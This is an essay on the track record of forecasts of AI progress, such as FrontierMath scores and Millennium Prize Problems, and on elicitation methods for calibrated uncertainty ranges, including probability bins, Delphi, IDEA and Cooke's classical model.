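If these are the probabilities of progress at least as fast as what occurred, a calibrated forecaster's would average about 50% over many questions, because outcomes would fall in the upper and lower halves of the forecasts equally often. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the experts about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters about once in a thousand times. The real odds are less extreme because the questions were not independent, as better language models helped with all four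 feats. Even so, both groups' forecasts were clearly too low.

The Olympiad question resembles a question about AGI because it asked for a year. On the same reading, both groups' 10% quantiles came after July 2025, so an 80% range would have begun too late to include the event. Fifteen Metaculus users came closer on a similar question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* Their 50% range, June 2025 to August 2026, included the July 2025 result, though the question required a publicly available model, which might put the date later.

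### Mathematics in 2026

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began forecasting AI progress in mathematics, and many of those forecasts now look far too slow. The panel's median expert later gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the experts' forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. The best model's score was 19% when the experts answered.

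| Highest score by the end of | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% |
| 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 94% |

The quantiles are medians across the experts. The 2025 result was just inside the 50% range. Todd reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. The question asks for the highest score achieved by each date, so the results for 2027 and 2030 can't be lower than that. A single miss would mean little, but the 2027 miss is strikingly large, with the score already 24 points above the 75% quantile more than a year early.

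The comparison depends on which FrontierMath problems are counted. The panel's question covers only the three easier tiers, as they stood in April 2025, and leaves out a fourth tier whose problems can take experts weeks or months. Todd doesn't say which tiers the 94% covers, but compares it with forecasts for the panel's question and gives a score for the end of 2025 that matches the result on those three tiers. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has revised at least the fourth tier, as the title of its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* indicates. If Epoch has also changed the easier problems, the institute's rules call for a fresh test on the original ones. The rules also allow the institute to adjust a score inflated by models having trained on the problems. A two-point correction would bring the 2030 result back inside the 50% range but make almost no difference to the miss for 2027.

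The score must also come from one model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, although 57% had been solved at least once by some model. Extrapolating from single runs would have given little warning that the score would reach 94% within a year, though the 57% figure was a better hint.

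Murphy and colleagues report that some experts came closer, with 23% giving a median of at least 90% for 2030. The general public did worse than the experts on all three dates. Its 50% range for 2025 was 20% to 35%, and the top end of its range for 2030 was only 65%.

The median expert on the same panel gave a 10% probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these seven mathematics problems, six of which were still open in 2025. In September 2026 AI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI.

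The forecast has not been formally settled. A "Yes" requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial help from AI. If AI only helped, a majority of five specialists must agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Some experts gave low probabilities because the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. The question requires only the report, not the award, but if there is no report by the end of 2027, the answer for that date will be "No". Experts who expected the institute to be slow may therefore be right about the question even if they underestimated how soon AI would solve the problem.

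One surprise at 10% is weak evidence of bad calibration, but the three probabilities are also points on a cumulative curve for the date of the first solution. If the curve rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, its median is mid-2038 and its 80% range starts at the end of 2027. Both solutions came before then. Individual experts' estimates for 2027 varied widely. The middle half were between 3% and 20%, and a tenth were above about 45%. Todd, who was on the panel, gave 7%. More than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave an even later median, about 2054, for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this sort.

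### Moving a range or widening it

The experts' FrontierMath range for 2027 was 38% to 70%, and its position was a bigger problem than its width. Stretching it equally in both directions to include the 94% result would have produced a range of 14% to 94%, two and a half times as wide. Much of the added width would have been useless, because models had already scored 19% and the highest score achieved can't go down. Moving the original range up by 24 points would have included the result without widening it.

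Most of the large misses in the recent record were forecasts that proved too low. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Todd reports that most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion by July.

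Todd's explanation of these errors is useful because other forecasters could make the same mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued, so the forecasts were too low. A forecaster who expects progress to follow one of two quite different trends should give a range that includes both, because a narrow range around the midpoint may miss whichever one occurs.

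Despite these results, a general rule that forecasters should bring their dates forward would have failed on many questions. It would have made the 2016 researchers less accurate. It would also have worsened the AI Digest forecasts for SWE-bench, where people expected scores to keep climbing towards 90% but the scores stopped at 81%. The same forecasters greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. On FrontierMath itself, an early group of 15 Metaculus users gave a 50% range of 52% to 78.5% for the end of 2025, as recorded in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The result was 40.7%, below that range. A later estimate from 22 users was 42.4%.

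People who expect very fast progress have also overestimated its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, developments that the scenario fits into twelve months take sixteen. This tests only whether the forecast was too fast or too slow, because a scenario has no range whose width could be tested. One of the scenario's numbers was too low, since it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

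In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic about new technology than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better AI forecasts may reflect an optimistic temperament as well as knowledge.

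How much to correct a forecast should therefore depend on what it predicts. Recent forecasts have been too slow mainly on mathematics, coding and other computer-based work, and on AI companies' revenue. Levermore found that by early 2023, AI had progressed faster than the 2016 researchers expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in robotics and game playing. This supports an earlier range for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which excludes physical work. It gives less support for moving the ranges for HLMI or the full automation of labour by the same amount, since both require machines to do physical jobs.

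The forecasts that proved too slow also come mostly from one period of unusually rapid progress. Muehlhauser (2016) discusses the older view that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI. If progress slows, forecasters who have recently moved all their dates earlier could make the opposite error. Where their own recent forecasts have been too slow, they have good reason to move the middle of a range earlier, but much less reason to move the late end by as much. Doing so would narrow the range on the late side, which the record of the last few years has hardly tested.

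### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so accuracy on the questions gives little guidance on whose views about the distant future to trust.

That result concerns the risk of catastrophe rather than when AGI will arrive, and with only 38 questions, luck could hide a modest connection. The questions may also have rewarded the wrong skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Neither rule helps much in judging whether AI will transform society.

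The AI Digest survey gives a more direct comparison, because participants said when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast the AI benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance. People who expected HLMI earlier also tended to forecast higher scores. But a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put HLMI decades away if they think the benchmarks capture little of what human workers do, and accurate benchmark forecasts can't show whether they are right about that.

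Some of the tournament's longer-term questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%.

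## Procedures for drawing a wider range from one person

People with the same knowledge give ranges of quite different widths depending on how they are asked. A forecaster whose range is too narrow may therefore only need a different question, although one whose range is in the wrong place needs better evidence about AI. Most experiments on this asked about temperatures, populations or historical dates, so their hit rates (how often the ranges contained the true value) are a poor guide to how well AI forecasters would do. The differences between procedures are more likely to carry over to AI forecasts, because the proposed causes of narrow ranges apply to almost any subject.

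### Asking for the range directly

The simplest procedure is to ask for two numbers. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked 103 people in Pittsburgh for a low and a high number between which they were 90% sure the city's highest temperature would fall on a day one month ahead. These ranges contained the true temperature 74% of the time. In two further experiments, 90% ranges requested directly contained the true value 29% of the time for a temperature in Washington, and 54% of the time for the years in which American presidents first won election.

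Some of that variation is luck. Everybody in the Pittsburgh experiment was forecasting nearly the same event, since the actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F, and the Washington figure comes from only 24 people. It is therefore more useful to compare two procedures within the same experiment than across experiments.

People often doubt the direct ranges they have just given. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) describes a study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave their own 90% ranges a much lower chance of being right, such as 50%. One reader of *The case for overconfidence is overstated* suggested that people are about 50% confident in the ranges they use in daily life. If so, a person asked for a 90% range may start from an everyday range and not widen it enough. Several procedures below work by getting people to admit the lower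 figure.

Asking directly for a range also works badly when the event may never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that AGI never arrives cannot give a 90% range for its arrival, because at most 85% of their probability falls between any two years. If asked for one anyway, they will probably name two years and leave out the 15%.

### Asking for each end separately

A small change is to ask for the two ends of the range in separate questions. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also gave one number they were 95% sure the temperature would be below, and another they were 95% sure it would be above. Together, these make a 90% range.

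Soll and Klayman, who tested this method earlier, thought that asking separately for a low and a high number makes people search their knowledge twice. They first think of reasons why the value might be low, then start again with reasons why it might be high. In the comparison that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, asking separately raised the hit rate by 18 percentage points.

The Pittsburgh experiment found no such gain. Asking for each end separately produced ranges about 33°F wide on average, compared with 24°F when people were asked for a range directly, yet both methods captured the correct answer 74% of the time. The extra width was spread very unevenly. Haran and colleagues found that eight people had given an extremely low or high end, and a few very wide ranges raise the average width without capturing many more correct answers.

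For AI, one question could be which year is early enough that the forecaster is 90% sure AGI will not have arrived by then, and the other which year is late enough that they are 90% sure it will have. A forecaster who gives "never" a 15% chance can truthfully answer that no such late year exists, which is useful information that the direct request gives them no chance to provide. A later section covers other ways the form of a date question affects the answer.

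### Letting people say how sure they are

The questioner can also leave the confidence level open. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a procedure with four steps:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your low and your high?

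In the more common three-step version, people start from a fixed confidence level, such as 80%, and give low and high estimates for that level, along with a best guess. In the four-step version, they choose their own range and then estimate how likely it is to contain the true value, which is easier than finding two numbers that match a given probability.

Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues ran three studies with 79 experts. Epidemiologists and public health specialists predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. In the pooled results, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. That shortfall of about 12 percentage points is much smaller than most earlier studies had found, but those studies used other people and other questions. Two of the three studies compared the four-step procedure directly with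 the three-step version, and the four-step version did better by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The margin of error runs from almost zero to nearly twice that difference, so the four-step version is probably better, but these data don't show by how much.

There is little evidence for one argument for the order of the steps, that a best guess given first would act as an anchor and pull the ends of the range inward. Haran's dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, cites work by Block and Harper in which giving a best guess first reduced overprecision, and Soll and Klayman found that when the best guess was given made no difference to the hit rate. The benefit more likely comes from the fourth question.

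Since each expert ends up with a different level of confidence, somebody has to convert the ranges before comparing them. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia*, for which experts estimated such things as the number of dogs on boats from Indonesia, converted every range to 80%. The method keeps the best guess where it is and stretches or shrinks the distance to each end in proportion to the confidence:

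new low = best guess − (best guess − low) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

new high = best guess + (high − best guess) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that AGI is 3 to 15 years away, with a best guess of 7. The multiplier is 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, so the 80% range runs from 1.7 to 17.7 years.

This arithmetic is convenient but doesn't widen the range enough. On a bell curve, turning a 60% range into an 80% range requires multiplying its width by 1.52. Multiplying by 1.33 gives only a 74% range. The formula can also give impossible dates. If the forecaster had given a low of 2 years and a confidence of 50%, the early end would fall a year in the past. For arrival dates, it is safer to ask the forecaster to widen the range until they are 80% sure of it.

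### Judging a range instead of producing one

A more radical step is to have the forecaster judge ranges instead of producing them. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) compared the two tasks using the populations of 188 countries. Twenty students each produced 120 ranges, such as the smallest range that they were 75% certain contained the population of Burma. Another twenty students saw the same ranges as statements ("The population of Burma lies between X and Y millions") and chose a probability from 0% to 100% that each was true.

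The students who judged ranges were overconfident by about ten percentage points, significantly less than those who had produced them. When the judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the students who had produced the original ranges, so judging had not taught them anything lasting about how little they knew. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two later experiments in which overconfidence was "almost abolished" when people judged the probability of the same ranges.

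The small-sample account of narrow ranges predicts this difference, because some of the examples the judge thinks of will lie outside the other person's range. But Hansson and colleagues point out that the benefit disappears if the judge thinks of exactly the same examples as the person who produced the range. This is a real worry with AI, where many forecasters have read the same few forecasts. An economist or a historian of technology is therefore a better judge of an AI researcher's range than a close colleague is.

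A person judging a range supplied by someone else gives its probability, but a planner usually wants a range with a chosen probability. Haran and colleagues describe how Winman, Hansson and Juslin produce one by asking for repeated judgments. If the person's probability for a range is below the target, the next range offered is wider, and if it is above, the next is narrower. With a target of 80%, a forecaster might give a 45% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2040, then 68% for 2028 to 2055, and finally 80% for 2027 to 2080, at which point the questions stop. The resulting ranges were less overprecise than ranges people gave directly, but people went back to narrow ranges as soon as they had to produce them unaided.

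*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer program that has people make a series of choices instead of naming numbers, then builds a range from the values those choices haven't ruled out. A version for transformative AI might ask whether it is more likely to arrive near 2032 or near 2055, then continue with other pairs of years. In four experiments, which included a forecasting task, the program greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight procedures that asked for numbers directly. It also produced more accurate best guesses, whereas most procedures for widening a range change only its width.

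### Spreading probability over bins

Haran and colleagues designed a procedure called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates) that makes people consider every possible value. The forecaster sees the whole scale divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, and these must add up to 100%. For temperatures in Pittsburgh, there were nine bins, from "below 40°F" to "110°F or above". A program then builds a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and adding its neighbours until the total reaches 90%, taking only part of the last bin if necessary.

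Forecasters asked directly for a range may leave out extreme values because they never thought of them. When they assign probabilities to bins instead, they can still give those values zero probability, but only after seeing them on the page. Judging ranges is also easier than producing one.

| Question | Direct 90% ranges that hit | 90% ranges from bins that hit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh, one month ahead | 74% | 88% |
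| Temperature in Washington, one month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which 16 presidents first won election | 54% | 77% |

The election question is the best test, because its 334 participants gave ranges for 16 outcomes instead of one. Ranges from bins averaged 36 years, twice as wide as the direct ones. Their hit rate was still 13 points short of 90%, even though all participants knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999. In all three experiments, the bins made people's ranges wider, but the midpoints were no closer to the truth than those of the direct ranges.

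Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that the wider ranges reflect greater uncertainty. Someone who sees nine bins may feel obliged to put a few percent in each, including those they consider impossible, and this would widen the range without changing what the person believes. Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence separately. Participants first made a best guess, such as how many points an American football team would score. Only some then spread probability over bins. Finally, all participants said how likely their best guess was to be within, say, five points of the result, and in one study they could bet on it.

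In ten studies, Hu and Simmons found that assigning probabilities to bins usually raised people's confidence and sometimes had no effect, although they had expected it to lower confidence. Giving the largest probability to the bins around their own guess seemed to convince people that the guess was right.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. An official who wants a range that contains the outcome may not care whether the forecaster feels less certain, as long as the range is wide enough. But if people widen their ranges because of the bins, whoever draws the bins partly decides how wide the ranges will be. There were signs of this in the Washington experiment, where Haran and colleagues divided the same scale into either ten or twenty bins, plus one at each end for extreme values. People given twenty bins put some probability in only 1.5 times as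 many bins as people given ten, so their answers covered about a quarter less of the scale. A questioner who uses bins for AI should therefore try at least two layouts on different people and attribute any large difference in their ranges to the layout.

Haran and colleagues also hoped that using bins would train people to give wider ranges afterwards. Direct ranges for the presidents' elections averaged 21 years when people gave them after using bins, compared with 16 years when people gave them first. In Haran's later experiments, this improvement appeared when the bins covered values that people had seen little evidence for, but not when people could easily think of examples for every bin. Hu and Simmons found no carry-over in what they consider a cleaner test, so it would be unwise to rely on this effect.

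Bins for an AI arrival date need a final one for "later or never". Haran recommends an extra bin at each end whenever a scale has no natural limits. In the temperature experiments, Haran and colleagues could treat an end bin as ten degrees wide, but "later or never" has no width, so its probability has to stay outside any range of years. An invented forecaster might answer like this:

| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
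|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028–2029 | 12% | 15% |
| 2030–2034 | 25% | 40% |
| 2035–2044 | 22% | 62% |
| 2045–2064 | 15% | 77% |
| 2065–2099 | 8% | 85% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 15% | 100% |

If probability is spread evenly within each bin, the running total reaches 10% in early 2029, 25% at the start of 2032, 50% in mid-2039 and 75% in 2062. The forecaster's 50% range is 2032 to 2062. The 80% range starts in 2029 but has no final year, because the running total is only 85% by 2100. Building the range outward from the most probable bin, as Haran and colleagues did, would be a mistake here. Their bins were equally wide, but these grow from two years to thirty-five, so a bin can have a high probability merely because it is long.

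### Reasons, briefings and practice

The remaining procedures keep the question the same and try to change what people think about when they answer it. The best known is to ask people why they might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), whose experiment Haran and colleagues review, argued that people look harder for evidence that supports their answer than for evidence against it. They had people choose between two answers to a question and then consider the evidence against their choice. This made people less confident, which was an improvement because those who felt very sure had been grossly overconfident.

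Their experiment concerned choices between two answers, so it doesn't show how much wider a range would become. To adapt the procedure for AI, an interviewer could ask forecasters to imagine that AGI has arrived by 2029 and explain how, then to imagine that it still hasn't arrived in 2070 and explain why. Asking about only one of these would tend to move the range instead of widening it. Even asking about both may not work, since in three of their studies Hu and Simmons tried several ways of making people less confident, and all of them either had no effect or made people more confident.

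A briefing supplies factors that people might not think of themselves. In a pilot study, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) briefed technology forecasters on policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology's future. They gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no briefing. Engineers think first about whether a machine can be made to work, and may forget lawsuits, electricity shortages or public opposition.

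How much such a briefing should widen a range for AI depends on the definition of arrival. Transformative AI requires a large effect on society, so slow adoption or strict regulation could delay it by many years. Slow adoption matters less for HLMI, though a shortage of chips or power could still delay the research. Forecasts have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress in mathematics and coding, and a briefing that covered only obstacles could make that error worse, because obstacles mostly push dates later. A balanced briefing would also include things that might speed AI up, such as government funding or AI doing more of the research.

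Calibration training has people give ranges for many questions, shows them how often their ranges contained the right answer, and lets them try again. *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004) notes that earlier attempts to cure overconfidence with feedback had mostly failed, and tests whether feedback would work under favourable conditions. People forecast data series, and their ranges were too narrow at first but improved significantly after feedback. According to the paper, they improved mainly by learning to judge how much random variation each series contained, rather than by making every range enormous.

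That is encouraging for forecasts of company revenues or benchmark scores, where new figures arrive often enough for people to learn how much they vary, but less so for the arrival of AGI, which has no past values to learn from. The thesis *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals* reports evidence that short-term memory limits how many examples people can use in a judgement, so experience in a field doesn't remove overconfidence by itself. Training might still help by teaching people to add a correction for what they haven't thought of.

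### Widening the range afterwards

If ranges are too narrow by a predictable amount, one could correct them with arithmetic rather than psychology. In December 2025, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a simple rule for this in the blog post that is the source of the factor of 1.56 mentioned earlier. The rule is to start with a best guess and a natural range around it, without thinking hard about probabilities, and then widen that range by a factor of about 1.5 to get a 50% range. For quantities that can't be negative, such as the number of years until AGI, Gelman widens the range on a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios.

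Suppose someone's natural range for the arrival of AGI is 3 to 15 years from now.

1. The middle on a log scale is the square root of 3 × 15, which is 6.7 years.
2. Each end differs from the middle by a factor of 2.24, since 15 ÷ 6.7 = 2.24 and 6.7 ÷ 3 = 2.24.
3. Widening by 1.5 on a log scale means raising that factor to the power 1.5, which gives 3.34.
4. The new ends are 6.7 ÷ 3.34, or about 2 years, and 6.7 × 3.34, or about 22 years.

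Widening a range of 3 to 15 years by half on a logarithmic scale gives about 2 to 22 years, which is then treated as a 50% range. The early end moves by one year and the late end by seven. On a linear scale, the same widening would give 0 to 18 years, and widening it slightly more would put the early end in the past.

A 50% range this wide implies very wide outer ranges. Gelman suggests tripling the width of the 50% range to get a 95% range, which on the log scale used here would run from about two months to 250 years. With a bell curve on the same scale, an 80% range would run from about eight months to 66 years. Few forecasters would accept eight months as their 10% quantile, and they may be right not to, since they can see what today's systems still fail at. The calculation treats the uncertainty as equal in both directions, but knowledge of the present usually limits the early end more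 than the late one. The rule also leaves out the possibility that AGI never arrives, so the range applies only if it does.

The rule rests on the assumption that a person's natural range contains the truth about a third of the time. Alpert and Raiffa's students did about that well when they were trying to give 50% ranges. Using the small-sample account, Hansson and colleagues calculated that a 50% range based on four examples will contain the true value 34% of the time if outcomes follow a bell curve. But the one-third figure is an average, and Alpert and Raiffa warned against simply telling people to spread out their ranges, because the results varied so much between people and between questions. In Budescu and Du (2007), 50% ranges were too wide, although 90% ranges were too narrow.

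The assumption fails for anyone who has already widened their range. If 3 to 15 years is already a calibrated 50% range, then the widened version is a 69% range on the log-scale bell curve, and calling it a 50% range would be underconfident. Gelman is aware of this, so the procedure starts from a natural range that the person hasn't yet tried to correct. But people who have spent years discussing AI timelines and know that forecasters tend to be overconfident may no longer have an uncorrected range to start from. If the errors in the AI Digest survey followed a bell curve, widening its 80% ranges by half would have raised their hit rate from about 77% to about 93%.

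Gelman's example was the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yards. The original range was 20,000 to 100,000, which the rule widened to 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure was 89,214, which the original range already included. One such result doesn't show whether the rule helps in general, but it illustrates how hard it is to know whether a particular range needs correcting.

*Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) presents a statistical model for correcting quantiles that experts have placed too close together. Fitting the correction to a particular expert requires a record of that expert's past ranges and their outcomes. No such record exists for AI arrival dates, so the correction has to come from other questions, on which the same person may be more or less overconfident.

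### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Main evidence | Effort | Effect on width and accuracy | Fit to open-ended dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct 90% range | Hit 29% to 74% in three experiments | One question | The baseline | Poor, as it leaves no room for "never" |
| Each end separately | 80% ranges hit 57%, against 39%; no gain in Pittsburgh | Two questions | Wider in Pittsburgh, without more hits | Good, if "no such year" is allowed |
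| Four steps | 80% ranges hit 68% among 79 experts | Four questions and a conversion | Conversion changes only the width | Fair; conversion can give past dates |
| Judging a given range | Overconfidence of 10 points or less | One question, or several rounds | Lowers the stated probability; further rounds widen the range | Good |
| Repeated choices | Much less overconfidence than with eight direct methods | Many choices on a computer | Best guesses improved too | Fair; "never" must be one of the choices |
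| Bins | Hit 74% to 88%, against 29% to 74% | One answer per bin | Width only | Good, with a "later or never" bin |
| Reasons for being wrong | Lower confidence in two-way choices | Some minutes of thought | No test on ranges | Good, if it covers early and late dates |
| Briefing on obstacles | Wider ranges in a pilot study | Preparing and giving the briefing | Wider ranges | Good, but favours late dates |
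| Training with feedback | Better ranges in one study, after many failures | Many practice forecasts | Not width alone | Indirect, as practice needs known outcomes |
| Gelman's rule | A calculation from older experiments | Under a minute | Width only | Fair; leaves out "never" |

Bins are probably the best starting point for eliciting an AI arrival date. They have been compared directly with the usual request for a range, they produce a whole cumulative curve, and they give "never" its own bin. Their main weakness is that their layout can affect the width of the range. As a partial check, the questioner can work out the 50% or 80% range from the bins, show it to the forecaster a few days later, and ask how likely it is to contain the arrival date. A forecaster who answers 60% for their own 80% range has good reason to widen it.

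Forecasters shouldn't simply combine all these procedures. One who has used bins, thought of reasons for being wrong and revised the range has already widened it, perhaps several times. Applying Gelman's factor as well would correct again for the range being too narrow, and nobody has measured how wide the result ought to be.

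## Panels, discussion and weighting by test questions

Improving a question does little to help an expert who misreads it or lacks a fact that a colleague knows. Researchers therefore often question several experts together and let them see one another's answers. Some researchers also ask the experts *test questions*, whose answers the researchers know or will soon know, to find out whose ranges deserve the most trust.

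### Letting experts compare answers

The oldest formal procedure is *Delphi*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, either changing the first answer or keeping it.
4. The organiser repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, then reports their middle and their spread.

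Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment. But people may move towards the middle just because others are there, so if a panel's dates for AGI get closer together over three rounds, that alone doesn't show that the panel has learned anything.

*IDEA* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts first investigate the question and privately give a range, usually by the four-step procedure that ends with their confidence in it. They then see the group's anonymous ranges and discuss the evidence with a facilitator. Finally, they make a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the results without requiring the experts to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to choose emerging issues, explains that this keeps peer pressure from distorting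 individual judgements.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried the method on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish observers would count per tow at one reef. They divided 76 participants at random into eight groups and ran the discussions by email. The median group's 80% ranges contained the true value on 9 of the 13 scorable questions before discussion and on 10 afterwards, while the width of the ranges stayed about the same.

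That is a gain of one question, and all eight groups answered the same 13, so a single unusual outcome could account for much of it. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion. The misunderstandings that discussion exposed are better evidence that it helps. One participant had put the starfish count at 60 and changed it to 0.6 after looking at the data again. The true figure was 0.14. A panel on AI could make similar errors if some members thought "AGI" included robots and others didn't.

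The *Sheffield method* does aim for agreement. The experts first write down their quantiles privately, and a facilitator shows the group the resulting curves. The experts discuss why they differ, then agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion. This gives the user a single curve with the reasons behind it. But the method relies heavily on the facilitator to stop one confident person from setting the answer, and the final curve can hide a deep disagreement. If half a panel expects AGI around 2030 and the other half around 2070, the agreed curve should have two humps, because a single hump centred on 2050 would represent nobody's view.

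None of these procedures identifies which experts to trust, and reputation is a poor guide. Hemming and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. Their participants named 85 men and 37 women when asked to recommend experts. But the median man's 80% ranges contained the true value 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the median woman, whose ranges were somewhat wider.

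### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from the late 1980s, weights experts by a measured score instead of by reputation. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for about ten test questions and for the questions the panel has met to answer. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bands. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of true values will fall in the lowest band over the long run, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

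The analyst compares these expected shares with the actual ones, using a formula that Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, also sets out for five quantiles:

D = 2*N* × the sum over the bands of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

*N* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in a band, and *p* is the share expected there. An empty band adds nothing to D. D is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. It is an ordinary p-value, which analysts read from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means the expert's stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

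Suppose two invented experts, Dina and Emil, answer ten test questions.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Dina | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Emil | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10.6 | 0.014 |

Half of the true values fell outside Emil's 90% ranges. His D is 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.2 ln 0.44 + 0.3 ln 6), or 10.6. A calibrated expert would have a D at least that high only about 14 times in a thousand.

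The second score, *information*, measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, and extends that span by a tenth at each end to form a background range. The score is the sum over the bands of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *r*), where *r* is the share of the background range that the band covers. An expert who puts a lot of probability in a narrow band therefore scores highly.

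Suppose one question is how many AI models above a certain size companies will release next year. Dina's quantiles are 10, 40 and 70, and Emil's are 80, 95 and 110. The answer turns out to be 60. These values span 10 to 110, so the background range runs from 0 to 120. Dina's bands cover 10, 30, 30 and 50 of those 120 units, which gives an information score of 0.40. Emil's cover 80, 15, 15 and 10, which gives 1.00. Assume both experts average the same on the other nine questions.

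An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Dina's product is 0.83 × 0.40 = 0.33, and Emil's is 0.014 × 1.00 = 0.014. Emil would get 4% of the total weight without a cut-off, but he gets none with the common cut-off of 0.05, so Dina's curve becomes the panel's. Emil's narrow ranges can't make up for his low calibration score, because information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, whereas calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands. In a larger panel, the analyst would average the curves of all experts above the cut-off in proportion to their weights.

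According to Cooke, the cut-off ensures that in the long run experts get their highest expected score only by stating what they believe. Analysts often choose whichever cut-off gives the combined curve the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

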